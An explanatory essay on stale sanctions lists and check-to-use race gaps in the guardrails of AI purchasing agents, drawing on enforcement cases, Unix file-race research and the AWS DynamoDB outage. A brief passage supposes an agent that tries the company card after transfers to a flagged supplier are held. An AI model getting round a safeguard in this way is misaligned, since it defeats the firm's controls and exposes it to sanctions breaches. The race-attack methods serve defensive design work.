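# Out-of-date lists and check-to-use gaps in the safety checks of AI agents

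## How an agent checks an action against an outside list

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can pay an invoice, order stock or change a customer's record without a person approving each step. A company that deploys an agent can add guardrails, which are checks outside the model's judgement that allow, block or hold an action. Many guardrails work by looking something up in an authoritative list, which is a list that an outside body keeps and whose entries decide whether an action is allowed. Whether a payment is lawful or a product is safe to buy often depends on such a list.

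For example, a construction firm might use an agent to buy forty portable heaters. The agent finds a supplier, agrees a price and prepares the payment. Before the payment goes out, the guardrail compares the supplier's name with the government's sanctions list, which names people and companies that the firm may not pay. The supplier also has a credential, a signed digital statement from the manufacturer that it is an authorised dealer. The guardrail checks whether this credential is on the manufacturer's list of revoked credentials. Last, it compares the heater's model number with the safety regulator's recall notices. The firm controls none of these lists, and either works from copies or pays a vendor that does.

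Sanctions lists show how much such a copy has to track. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has thousands of names on its main list, updates its lists frequently and emails changes to anyone who signs up, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Even a perfect copy would be incomplete, because OFAC's rules also put a company off limits if sanctioned persons own 50 percent or more of it, whether or not the company is listed. The guardrail therefore also needs ownership data, which no government publishes as a tidy list.

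### Four delays and a gap

Suppose the firm screened the heater supplier when they began doing business in March, and the guardrail now only looks up the supplier's stored status. One Monday, the government decides to sanction the supplier. Four things must happen before the guardrail stops a payment, and each can be late. The government must publish the entry, and the firm must add it to its local copy of the list. The firm must then rescreen, which means checking its existing suppliers against the changed list. Finally, someone must act on the match by blocking the supplier in the payment system. The times below are invented.

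| Time | Event | Delay added | Hours since the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | The government decides to list the supplier | none | 0 |
| Mon 15:00 | The government publishes the entry | publication, 6 h | 6 |
| Tue 03:00 | The firm's copy updates overnight | local copy, 12 h | 18 |
| Wed 03:00 | The firm rescreens its existing suppliers | rescreening, 24 h | 42 |
| Wed 11:00 | A compliance officer suspends the supplier in the payment system | block, 8 h | 50 |
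| Wed 17:00 | The bank releases a payment that passed the guardrail just before 11:00 | check-to-use gap, 6 h | 56 |

The delays add up because each step starts only when the one before it has finished. Their sum, D, is 50 hours here. The last row gives the check-to-use gap, g, which is the time between a check and the action that relies on it and is not part of D. Security engineers call the flaw this gap creates TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". Any check made less than D hours after the decision wrongly passes the supplier, and the money moves g hours after the check, so wrong payments can go out for up to D + g hours after the decision.

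A firm that pays its vendor for updates every minute but rescreens only once a day gets less benefit from them than it probably thinks. If the guardrail instead compared the supplier's name with the local copy of the list on every order, this would eliminate the rescreening and block delays and cut the exposure from 56 hours to 24. The gap g would remain even if D were zero.

A British case shows how a payment can become prohibited after it is ordered but before it is made. In its notice *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that enforces financial sanctions, fined Apple's Irish subsidiary over two App Store payments. On 6 June 2022, the subsidiary instructed its bank to pay about £356,000 to Okko, a Russian streaming company. At 11:00 on 29 June, the UK government published the designation of Okko's owner,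 JSC New Opportunities, adding it to the sanctions list. The money went out on 30 June. Even a fully up-to-date list would not have flagged the payment on 6 June, because it was still allowed then. To stop it, the subsidiary would have had to repeat the check immediately before the payment took effect, which is called revalidation, and then cancel the payment within what OFSI called a "narrow window".

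### Old data, missed matches and outages

The subsidiary instructed the second payment on 30 June, the day after the designation, and about £279,000 reached Okko on 28 July, so haste does not explain it. The bank was Deutsche Bank's London branch, which received its own penalty. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) on that branch reports that the bank's screening vendor had already added JSC New Opportunities to its data. The bank screened Okko's name for both payments, but no alert came up because the vendor's data did not connect Okko with its new owner. Press articles had reported the change of ownership in May.

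In Okko's case, the copy of the sanctions list was current, so its age would have looked reassuring, but the ownership data around it were out of date. A vendor's advertised refresh rate can mislead in the same way. Staleness is the difference between the data a check uses and the current authoritative list. Engineers measure it by the age of the data, but age is only a stand-in. A month-old copy is still accurate if nobody has changed the list, and a ten-minute-old copy can lack the one entry that matters.

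A matching error occurs when the comparison misses an entry on a current list, so it calls for better name comparison rather than fresher data. Bank of Scotland's screening, for example, passed a customer whose passport spelled a listed name differently, and OFSI fined the bank £160,000 (*Imposition of Monetary Penalty*).

In an outage, the check gets no usable answer because the publisher, the vendor or the connection between them and the firm is down. This is the easiest fault to notice, provided the software reports it. Staleness and matching errors are harder to notice because they produce the same "no match" result as an innocent supplier. A badly written guardrail can also report an outage as "no match" by treating an empty reply as a clean one. The result is a silent failure, in which the check keeps returning "no match" although it is no longer working properly.

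### Errors in both directions, and strict liability

An agent working from a stale copy of the list, such as last month's, will let through a supplier that the government has since added and stop one that it has since removed. OFAC takes many entries off its main list each year, for instance because a listed person has died or has changed the behaviour that led to the listing.

Such a refusal can do more harm than losing a sale. Under American sanctions law, blocking a payment means freezing it. The firm must put the funds into a separate interest-bearing account, allow only debits that OFAC has authorised, and report the freeze within ten business days. Someone whose money a bank has frozen through mistaken identity has to apply to OFAC for a licence to get it released. A purchasing agent that can freeze funds because of an outdated entry can therefore do damage that takes a while to undo.

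Sanctions law punishes the two errors very unequally. Paying a listed party falls under strict liability, so a firm can face a penalty without being at fault. This is fairly new in Britain. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (February 2026) explains that, under the statute, when the Treasury decides whether a firm has breached a prohibition, any requirement that the firm "have known, suspected or believed any matter is to be ignored". The change does not affect criminal prosecution. The maximum civil penalty is £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever is greater.

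The Okko payments show how much difference strict liability makes. It took effect on 15 June 2022. Apple's subsidiary had made two similar payments in April, worth about £1.16 million together, and OFSI did not treat them as breaches because they came before that date. The two later payments totalled little more than half as much, but OFSI imposed penalties of £390,000 on the subsidiary and £165,000 on Deutsche Bank. In both cases OFSI found no intent, no knowledge and no cause to suspect a breach. Firth and O'Connor (2026) write in *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* that absence of fault may reduce a penalty but "is not sufficient to avoid" one.

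OFSI "does not necessarily expect" automated screening to stop payments completed very close to the time of designation, and it included the June payment only because the July one followed. Firth and O'Connor read this as some tolerance for isolated failures that do not point to wider control problems. That seems right, but the tolerance is in how OFSI enforces the rules. Neither notice sets a grace period, and the June payment still counted as a breach. American practice looks similar. Civil liability often does not depend on knowledge, and one factor OFAC weighs in choosing its response is how soon after sanctions were imposed the violation occurred.

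Delegating the check does little to protect a firm either. OFSI held both firms responsible for what their vendors' data had missed. The construction firm would presumably be treated the same way if its agent paid a listed supplier because an out-of-date copy of the list showed no match. That the payment was made in good faith would affect the size of the penalty at most. A firm that wrongly turns away a delisted supplier breaches no sanctions prohibition, so firms have a legal incentive to refuse whenever they are in doubt.

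### Fail open, fail closed or hold

Someone has to decide in advance what the guardrail does when it cannot complete a check. It can fail open, which lets the action proceed, fail closed, which refuses it, or hold, which suspends it until the check can be completed. If the recall database is down when the agent orders its heaters, a guardrail that fails open lets the purchase go through, one that fails closed cancels the order, and one that holds keeps the order in a queue until the database is back. Holding is often a good compromise for a purchase that can wait until tomorrow, but the results of the other checks get older while the order sits in the queue. The guardrail needs to check the supplier and the credential again before releasing the order, or the hold will have widened the check-to-use gap.

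*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that control access to stored information. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice.

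Sanctions lists, revocation records and recall notices all identify what to exclude. A supplier passes if its name is absent, but the name may be absent because the data are missing or out of date. The firm cannot turn the government's list into a list of permitted suppliers, but it can require its own guardrail to confirm the age of its copy and complete the search before treating "no match found" as permission. If data are missing, the guardrail then refuses or holds the action and notifies someone.

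Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a check of every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder say that designers should examine "skeptically" any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an authority check, and that if someone's authority changes, the system must systematically update the remembered results. The stored supplier status in the timeline above is a remembered result, and so is the whole local copy of the list. The firm can't easily follow this advice because the change of authority happens inside a government department, and the firm can update its remembered results only after it learns of the change. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings that a design needs another look, not as absolute rules.

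### Why a cut-off copy cannot guarantee a current answer

Better engineering cannot remove the choice between failing open and failing closed when the connection to the source breaks. By the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if partitions can happen. Consistency means that every answer is the one a single central machine would give if it handled all requests in order. Availability means that every request eventually gets a response. A partition is a break in the network that loses every message between one group of machines and another. The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured the theorem in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it two years later in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

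The heater supplier can illustrate the proof. Suppose the link between the government's server and the firm's copy is broken, and the government may or may not have added the supplier since it broke. The copy has received no messages in either case, so its software must behave the same way in both. Returning "not listed" is wrong if the government has added the supplier, and returning "listed" is wrong if it hasn't. The software can avoid error by never responding, but then it is no longer available. Waiting longer doesn't help, because no message will arrive to distinguish the two cases.

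*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) reports that many authors now prefer a narrower wording of the theorem, in which a system can be both consistent and available while the network is whole and must choose between them only during a partition. The common summary, "pick any two" of the three properties, is misleading. The narrower wording is more useful for the purchasing agent because it places the choice at a particular moment, when a query to the list has gone unanswered for too long.

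How long an agent should wait for a reply depends on the network. If messages can take any length of time, software cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. If a message takes at most a known time t to arrive, and the source takes at most a known time p to process it, a reply that has not arrived within 2t + p will not arrive. Gilbert and Lynch describe a system that then returns the best value it has, which may be stale. If that value is "not listed", the check fails open. They also define a weaker guarantee, which allows stale answers during a break in communication but requires them to stop within a fixed time after messages get through again. A sanctions check with this guarantee could still use stale answers for as long as the break lasts.

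Under the CAP theorem, a hold gives up availability for as long as the link is down, so it works only if the purchase can wait. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, a 2012 survey by Gilbert and Lynch, notes that in most real systems a late enough response is as bad as none. A site without heating in January, for example, may not be able to wait for a purchase. The survey also points out that different parts of one system can make different trade-offs. During an outage, the purchasing agent can keep comparing prices from a day-old catalogue, where a stale answer does little harm, while it holds the payment until it can check the sanctions list.

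The theorem concerns only whether an answer is current when the system gives it. Even if the link works perfectly, the guardrail can get a correct "not listed" answer at 10:59 and the government can publish the supplier's name at 11:00, while the payment is still in the bank's queue.

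## Races between check and use in operating systems and cloud services

An operating system can have the same problem as the construction firm, but the gap lasts microseconds instead of hours. A program checks that it may use a file, someone changes which file the name refers to, and the program uses the new file without checking it. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on who acts first. Researchers had described such flaws by the 1970s. Files are easy to experiment on, so later researchers could propose repairs, break them and prove which ones can work. Their results are a good guide to how much a purchasing agent gains by checking a supplier again.

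### A file name that leads somewhere else

On Unix and similar systems, such as Linux and macOS, a program normally runs with the rights of the person who started it. Some programs need more rights, such as a printing program that has to write to a queue ordinary users cannot modify. Unix therefore lets an administrator mark a program as "setuid", which makes it run with the rights of its owner. The owner is often root, the account that can read and change every file on the machine.

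Such a program must refuse to print a file that the user could not have opened without its help. Since 1979, Unix has had a function for this called access, which reports whether the person who started the program may read or write a particular file. The natural way to use it takes two steps:

1. Call access with the file's name, and stop if the answer is no.
2. Call open with the same name, then read or write the file.

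Both steps work correctly, but the operating system looks up the file name afresh each time by following a path through the directories. A user who controls one of those directories can change where the path leads between the steps. The name might lead to the user's own letter at step 1 and to the system's password file at step 2. The program would then open the password file with root's rights, although it had checked only the letter.

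*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives two conditions for an exploitable flaw of this type. The programming condition is that a program has an interval between two operations, and the later one relies on a fact the earlier one established. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can change that fact during the interval. If only the administrator can change the directories, the interval still exists, but nobody can exploit it.

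Whether the programming condition holds depends on whether the program refers to the file by name or by file descriptor, which is a number that the operating system assigns when the program opens the file. Two operations that use the same name can reach different files. A descriptor stays tied to the same file whatever happens to the name, so every operation through it reaches that file. A program that opens a file by name and then uses only the resulting descriptor is therefore safe.

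For the environmental condition, Bishop and Dilger look at every part of the route. Let w be true for a part that an untrusted user can change. For a file f inside directories d1, d2 and so on, they prove that

w(d1/d2/.../f) = w(d1) or w(d2) or ... or w(f).

One badly protected directory is enough to expose everything below it. Something similar went wrong with the Okko payments. The bank checked Okko's own name, but the change was one level up, in its ownership.

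Bishop and Dilger also wrote a tool that searches source code for suspicious pairs of operations. The tool reported 24 pairs in version 8.6.10 of sendmail, a program that delivers email, and they confirmed by hand that five were real flaws. One of the five let a user loosen the permissions on other people's confidential files. The next release fixed it on systems with a function that changes permissions through a file descriptor instead of a file name. No tool can find every such flaw without false alarms, because whether an arbitrary program contains one is undecidable.

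### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, first proved that repeating the check cannot stop an attacker who wins every race. They assume that the program can check permission only through the file's name, and that no function both checks permission and opens the file in one indivisible step. The attacker points the name to a harmless file just before each check and to the protected file just after it. Every check passes and every other operation finds the same protected file, so the program detects no inconsistency, however many checks it makes. Dean and Hu note that the result also applies to things other than files, as long as a program cannot check and acquire them in one step.

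Dean and Hu then dropped the assumption that the attacker wins every race. If the attacker instead wins each race independently with probability p, the chance of winning n races in a row is pⁿ. In Dean and Hu's scheme, the program checks and opens the file once, then repeats both steps in k extra rounds, confirming each time that it has opened the same file as before. The attacker has to switch the file between each of the 2k + 2 alternating checks and opens, which means winning 2k + 1 races. With the seven extra rounds that Dean and Hu suggested, the attacker has to win 15 races, and at p = 0.1 the chance of that is 10⁻¹⁵.

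Their measurements seemed to leave a wide margin. Against the ordinary two-step version, their attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on one single-processor machine and once in 1.5 million on another. On a two-processor machine it succeeded 117,573 times in a million, or about 12 percent. Even at that rate, the odds of winning all 15 races are roughly one in 90 trillion. In another test, they made the races easy to win by having the program pause for random lengths of time. The attack then succeeded in 99,992 of 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds, 43,479 with one, 16,479 with two and 550 with five, so each extra round cut the success rate by more than half.

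Dean and Hu had also seen that when the pauses had a fixed length and the attacker could synchronize perfectly with the program, the attacker's success rate stayed near 100 percent even with a moderately large number of rounds. They added random delays to prevent this.

The delays did not help for long. In a reply that reused Dean and Hu's main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) beat the seven-round defence in 92, 98 and 100 of 100 trials on three versions of Unix. With 100 rounds they still won between 22 and 100 of 100 trials, and with 1,000 rounds, which they tried only on Linux, they won 83. The attacker chooses the file name, and the operating system takes far longer to look up some names than others. By choosing slow names, the attacker made the program wait for the disk at each step. The attacker could also tell when each step had begun,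 and so had enough time to make the next switch.

The exponent gives little protection once p is close to 1:

| Chance of winning one race | Chance of winning all 15 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 90% | 21% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% |

Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the races are independent, and an attacker who can slow the program makes them depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker manages to slow the program in 1 percent of attempts and then wins every race, but otherwise wins each race with a probability of 10 percent. The chance of winning all 15 is

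0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1¹⁵ ≈ 0.01.

More rounds shrink only the second term, which is already negligible, so the attacker still succeeds about once in a hundred attempts. Someone who measured single races would find an average success rate of about 11 percent. Raising that rate to the fifteenth power would underestimate the attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than a trillion.

A guardrail can fail this way even without an attacker. If last night's copy of the sanctions list lacks the heater supplier's name, three lookups in that copy will all return the same wrong answer. A second check adds protection only if it can fail for different reasons than the first, for example because it queries the government's website.

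Hu later wrote that Borisov and colleagues had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the 2004 scheme. In 2008, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues tried to make repeated checks work by removing the attacker's control over lookup time (*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*). Their program follows the file's path one part at a time and repeats the checks at each part, so a path that is long and slow to look up no longer lengthens the gap between checks.

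To test this, they gave the attacker an advantage that no real attacker should have, by making the program announce each step before taking it. They ran up to six attackers at once on five multiprocessor machines. The attackers' best success rate in a single round was nearly 6 percent. If a round takes time t and the attacker wins it with probability p, the expected time until the attacker wins k rounds in a row is about t/pᵏ. Slowing the program raises p, but it also raises t, which partly offsets the attacker's gain. With files on a local disk, the shortest expected time to a successful attack was a little over a month for k = 7, more than 2.5 years for k = 8 and 53 years for k = 9.

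With files on a network drive, the most vulnerable machine would have withstood attack for less than ten months at k = 9. Tsafrir and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not prove the defence secure. The formula again treats the rounds as independent, and the defence assumes that attackers cannot "systematically and consistently slow down" the program. A year later, Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke this defence too, along with a race detector built into the core of the operating system. They concluded that programmers should use provably secure methods.

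### Binding the check to the thing used

The repairs that have held up remove the gap between check and use. The simplest way is to let the operating system check permission as part of opening the file. In the version that Borisov and colleagues tested, the privileged program starts a helper that gives up its extra rights and then tries to open the file as the ordinary user. The attempt fails if the user may not read the file. If it succeeds, the helper passes the file descriptor back to the program, which never needs the file's name again.

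On Linux, the helper took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls. Dean and Hu's scheme took 30 microseconds with seven rounds and 393 with a hundred. Tsafrir and colleagues objected that giving up rights and passing descriptors work differently on different versions of Unix, so they kept trying to make repeated checks work. They also saw that a program could avoid relying on probabilities by opening each part of the path and then reading its permissions through the descriptor. *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, took this approach further. Dean and Hu thought the definitive solution was a change to the operating system, such as an option that makes `open` itself apply the rights of the person who started the program.

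An operation is atomic if nothing else can happen between its parts. Each Unix call is atomic by itself, but a sequence of two calls is not, so another process can replace a file after a program checks its permissions with `access` and before the program opens it with `open`.

Databases often use an atomic operation called compare-and-swap, which changes a record only if the record still has the value that the software read earlier. A version number that goes up with every change makes the comparison reliable. The construction firm could use it as follows:

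1. The payment software reads the heater supplier's record, which has the status "active" and the version number 41.
2. While the software prepares the payment, a compliance officer suspends the supplier, and the version number becomes 42.
3. The software sends the database an instruction to release the payment if the version is still 41.
4. The database compares the numbers and refuses, and the software has to start again from the new record.

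Comparing the status alone would be weaker, because it would not reveal that the firm had suspended and reinstated a supplier. A version-bound approval applies the same idea to a decision. It specifies the version of the data it is based on and is void once a newer version exists. Researchers have since tested such fixes on language-model agents.

The comparison has to happen when the action takes effect. In the earlier timeline, a compare-and-swap in the firm's own database just before the suspension would have succeeded, and the bank would still have released the money six hours later.

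### The AWS outage of October 2025

A stale check can do damage without an attack. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how one brought down a large part of Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia in October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Software connects to it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. DynamoDB's addresses belong to load balancers, machines that spread the traffic. These addresses change constantly, so AWS updates them automatically.

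A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers for each DynamoDB address name, or endpoint. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that updates can continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied, and then worked through the endpoints one by one. This was usually quick. On the night of 19 October it went wrong:

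1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it newer and started work, but ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The faster Enactor then began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
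6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the endpoint's addresses disappeared.

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it was made, but AWS writes that it "was stale" by the time the plan reached the main endpoint. The summary does not explain why the delays were so long. The clean-up also seems to have had a weakness, because it judged a plan by its age without making sure that the plan was out of use.

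New connections began failing at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The deletion had also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the records by hand. They identified the cause by 12:38 am and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, and customers could reconnect by 2:40 am. Dependent services took longer to recover, and the event lasted more than 14 hours. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add more protection against wrong plans.

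The system already had a form of compare-and-swap, which Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a talk (Kazuya published a machine transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Each endpoint had a lock, a record naming the Enactor allowed to change that endpoint. Every update first checked that this record was unchanged, and the whole update failed if it had changed. Howard said that the locking worked well and did not cause the outage. But the lock controlled only which Enactor could write, so an Enactor that held it could still write an outdated plan. If each update had also compared the plan's version with the one in place, it would presumably have rejected the old plan.

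*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) models the outage in TLA+, a language for describing a system precisely enough that software can try out the possible orders of events. No race could occur while the model represented an Enactor's work as one atomic action, but the race appeared once the model split that work into receiving the plan, applying it and cleaning up old plans.

Howard said that during the outage, a DNS lookup for DynamoDB returned no error and no addresses. Customers noticed at once because they could not connect. An empty reply from a sanctions database could instead cause a failure that no one notices.

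### Why nobody can lock a sanctions list

A program can hold a file open, and a database can lock a supplier's record while it releases a payment, because in each case one system controls both the thing checked and the action. An agent cannot lock a government's list, because the government keeps the list and the bank moves the money. The government can therefore designate a supplier before a heater order clears. The firm can run a compare-and-swap against its own copy of the list, but this confirms only that the copy has not changed. It does not shorten the delay D before a new entry reaches the copy.

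File descriptors also solve a somewhat different problem, in which a file name stays the same but comes to refer to another file. When a government sanctions a supplier, only the company's legal status changes. The firm should still tie its approval to the supplier's registration number and bank account so that nobody can substitute another payee after the check, but this won't detect new sanctions against the supplier.

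The firm cannot check the government's list and pay in one atomic step, so some gap will remain. Governments do not normally time their designations to fall between the check and a particular payment, so shortening the gap helps the firm much more than it helped the Unix programs, where an attacker could stretch it again. If designations fall at random times, checking one minute before the money moves instead of six hours before makes it 360 times less likely that one falls in the gap. The gap can still grow if the bank queues the payment after the last check, so the firm needs either a faster payment method or a bank that checks again before releasing the money.

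## How fast a new sanctions entry takes effect: MidFirst Bank, Wise and the EU rule for instant payments

An instant transfer would shrink the construction firm's check-to-use gap to seconds, but it would not shorten D, the delay between the government's decision and the firm's systems acting on it. Regulators have published enough clock times in two cases, one American and one British, to measure most of D. The European Union has since adopted a rule for instant payments that works only if D is very short.

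### MidFirst Bank and the first afternoon

At 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020, OFAC added two people to its main sanctions list under its rules against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Both had accounts at MidFirst Bank, an American bank, which now had to block them. MidFirst did so two weeks later. Until then it went on processing their payments, which OFAC (2022) set out in an enforcement release:

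| Period | Payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September, 2:00 to 5:48 p.m. | 5 | $604,000.00 | 98.4% |
| 22 September to 5 October | 29 | $9,879.02 | 1.6% |

The delay arose because MidFirst misread its contract with its screening vendor. The vendor checked new customers and existing customers whose name or address had changed every day, but it compared the whole customer base with the list only once a month. MidFirst believed that the daily run covered everyone. The bank's own screening also ran monthly and found the two customers on the same day as the vendor did, so it did not shorten the delay. Someone listed just after a monthly run could have kept using an account for up to 30 days.

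If MidFirst had rescreened all its customers at 3:00 every morning, it would have found the two customers after 14 hours instead of 14 days and stopped nearly all of the 29 small payments. But it would have missed 98 percent of the value, because the five large payments had gone through by 5:48 p.m. on the first day. To stop all five, the daily run would have had to finish between 12:36 and 2:00 p.m. A run at a random time of day would have had about a 6 percent chance of finishing in that window (84 minutes out of 1,440).

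Daily rescreening would probably look effective to a compliance department that counted payments instead of dollars, because 29 of the 34 payments came after the first day.

The dollar figure overstates the harm. Two of the five large payments, worth $400,000 together, only moved money between one customer's accounts at MidFirst. Without them, about $204,000 of the remaining $214,000, or 95 percent, still moved on the first afternoon.

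OFAC does not report whether the two customers knew about their listing when they moved the money. But it counted the two-week delay against MidFirst partly because the delay "could have aided asset flight". Listings are public, so a customer who learns of one has a reason to empty the account before the bank reacts. The customer is then racing the bank, much as in the attacks on file checks, and the timing of payments relative to designations is not random. The construction firm is in a better position than MidFirst because a supplier cannot take money out of a buyer's account. But a newly listed supplier could offer a discount for payment today, and an agent told to find the best price might accept.

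OFAC did not fine MidFirst but issued a Finding of Violation, a formal decision that the bank had broken the rules, because MidFirst had reason to know how often its vendor rescreened existing accounts. Nearly all the money moved in the first few hours, and OFAC counted this in the bank's favour. That suggests OFAC is more forgiving of a delay of a few hours than of one lasting two weeks, which is a sensible way to assign blame, even though most of the money moved during the shorter delay.

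In November 2020, MidFirst began rescreening its entire customer base by hand whenever OFAC changed the list. A month later, the vendor started running its own full screening more often. Rescreening after each change removes the wait for the next scheduled run, but the delay still depends on how quickly the bank learns of the change and acts on a match.

### Wise: a suspended account and a working card

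Wise Payments, a British company that provides accounts and debit cards, had a business customer whose owner or controller the UK government listed on 29 June 2022, the same day as Okko's owner. OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023) gives the time of each step:

| Time | Event | Since the previous event | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 29 June, 11:05 | The person appears on the UK list | none | 0 |
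| Thu 30 June, 00:59 | Wise's data vendor adds the person | 13 h 54 min | 13 h 54 min |
| Thu 30 June, 04:20 | Wise rescreens its customers, gets an alert and suspends the account | 3 h 21 min | 17 h 15 min |
| Thu 30 June, 07:25 | An employee of the company withdraws £250 with the debit card | 3 h 5 min | 20 h 20 min |
| Fri 1 July, 05:24 | A Wise reviewer finds a likely match and passes it to the specialist team | 21 h 59 min | 42 h 19 min |
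| Mon 4 July, 11:02 | Wise blocks the card | 77 h 38 min | 119 h 57 min |

The vendor and the rescreening together took a little over 17 hours. People then took nearly 103 hours, or 86 percent of the total, largely because the specialist team did not look at the case on Friday or work at weekends. If Wise had bought faster data, the alert might have come on Wednesday afternoon, but the card would have kept working.

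The debit card kept working because of a deliberate policy. When screening produced a possible match, Wise held transfers into and out of the account but failed open on the card, leaving it active until someone had resolved the alert. Wise told OFSI that a large proportion of its sanctions alerts were false and that it had a regulatory duty to treat customers fairly.

The worry about false alerts is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 alerts include five real matches. The reviewer at Wise first looked at this alert 25 hours after it came up. If Wise had blocked every card for that long, 995 innocent customers would have lost the use of their cards for a day, possibly while travelling. But the harm depends on how long the review takes. If Wise reviewed each alert within an hour, the 995 customers would hardly notice the block, and the five listed ones would still have no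 access.

OFSI called the policy "inappropriate" and said that a firm which identifies a sanctions risk should promptly restrict "all forms of access to funds or economic resources". Only £250 was involved, but OFSI judged the breach moderately severe because of the weakness in Wise's controls, and it published the report instead of imposing a fine. OFSI's criticism seems right. Wise considered the alert serious enough to stop transfers, which is a considerable burden on an innocent customer, yet it left a listed customer another way to get at the money. Faster review would have helped innocent customers without leaving that gap. Wise has since hired more staff, introduced weekend working for the specialist team, and begun blocking the account and all its cards as soon as a possible match appears.

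For a purchasing agent, a hold therefore has to cover every way the agent can pay. If a guardrail stops bank transfers to a flagged supplier but the agent also has a company card, the agent may try the card, since its task is to get the heaters. Reviewers' working hours are also part of D. OFSI expects firms to review alerts at weekends if they do business then, as a firm does when its agent buys around the clock.

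### The delay before the list changes

The MidFirst and Wise timelines both begin when the name appeared on the list, but a designation can take legal effect earlier. According to OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance*, the Foreign Office, which keeps the UK Sanctions List, aims to update it within one working day when a new listing comes into force. A listing that takes effect on a Friday afternoon could therefore appear on Monday afternoon, 72 hours later, and still meet the target. The government can be much quicker. Wise's customer was on the list by 11:05 on the day of the designation. But a firm estimating its worst case should use the target, and the government may miss even that.

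The aim is to make all other changes within three working days. That presumably includes removals, so a supplier that the government cleared on a Thursday could stay on the list until the following Tuesday. Until then, the construction firm's guardrail would block the supplier because it is on the list, even though it is no longer sanctioned.

A publisher can also replace the list itself. Until January 2026, OFSI kept a separate consolidated list of financial sanctions targets, which Wise screened against. *UK Sanctions List change in format* explains that the UK Sanctions List replaced it on 28 January 2026. If the old file stayed online, software that still downloaded it every night would miss every new name without reporting an error. Measuring age from the last download would not reveal this, because the software would record its copy as only a few hours old. A guardrail should also look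 at when the publisher last changed the file, and raise an alarm if an active list has gone unusually long without a change.

### The EU rule: screen customers and leave payments alone

In an instant transfer under EU law, the money must reach the payee's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. This leaves no time for someone to investigate a possible match. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) deals with the problem by moving the sanctions check away from the payment. Its Article 5d applies to payment providers, meaning banks and similar firms, that offer instant transfers in euros. It has three parts:

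1. Providers must check whether any of their customers are subject to an EU asset freeze or to an EU ban on making funds available to them, "at least once every calendar day".
2. They must also do this "immediately after the entry into force" of any new or amended measure of this kind.
3. While an instant transfer is under way, neither the payer's provider nor the payee's may check the payer or the payee against these measures again.

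Providers have had to comply since 9 January 2025. The maximum fine in each member state must be at least 10 percent of annual turnover for a company and at least €5 million for an individual.

Recital 25 of the regulation, part of its official statement of reasons, explains why the law forbids providers from screening each instant payment against sanctions lists. Providers that did so flagged a very high number of payments, most of which involved nobody on a list. Staff could investigate a match on an ordinary transfer and release the payment later, but they could not do this with an instant transfer, so they rejected it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) listed these wrongful rejections among four causes of the low use of instant transfers, which made up only 11 percent of euro credit transfers at the end of 2021.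 Some member states already relied on frequent customer screening for domestic payments.

The argument for the rule is that every payer and payee is some provider's customer. If each provider has checked its own customers against the current list, both parties to a payment have already been screened, and checking the payment again only adds false alerts. Under Recital 26, a freeze should apply to the account, so that a listed person cannot start an instant transfer and the provider immediately freezes any money that arrives. A provider also tends to know more about its own customers than about strangers named in a payment message. It may have a date of birth or the name of a company's owner, which help distinguish a real match from a coincidence. The screening of Okko needed better ownership records.

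Under the EU rule, providers rely on the remembered results of earlier checks. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted such results unless the system keeps them up to date, which the duty to rescreen immediately is meant to do.

The time limit also means that providers cannot hold a single payment. If the payer's provider has not received confirmation within ten seconds that the money has arrived, it must restore the payer's account as if the payment had never happened. The provider can still place a hold, but only on the customer's account and before the payment begins.

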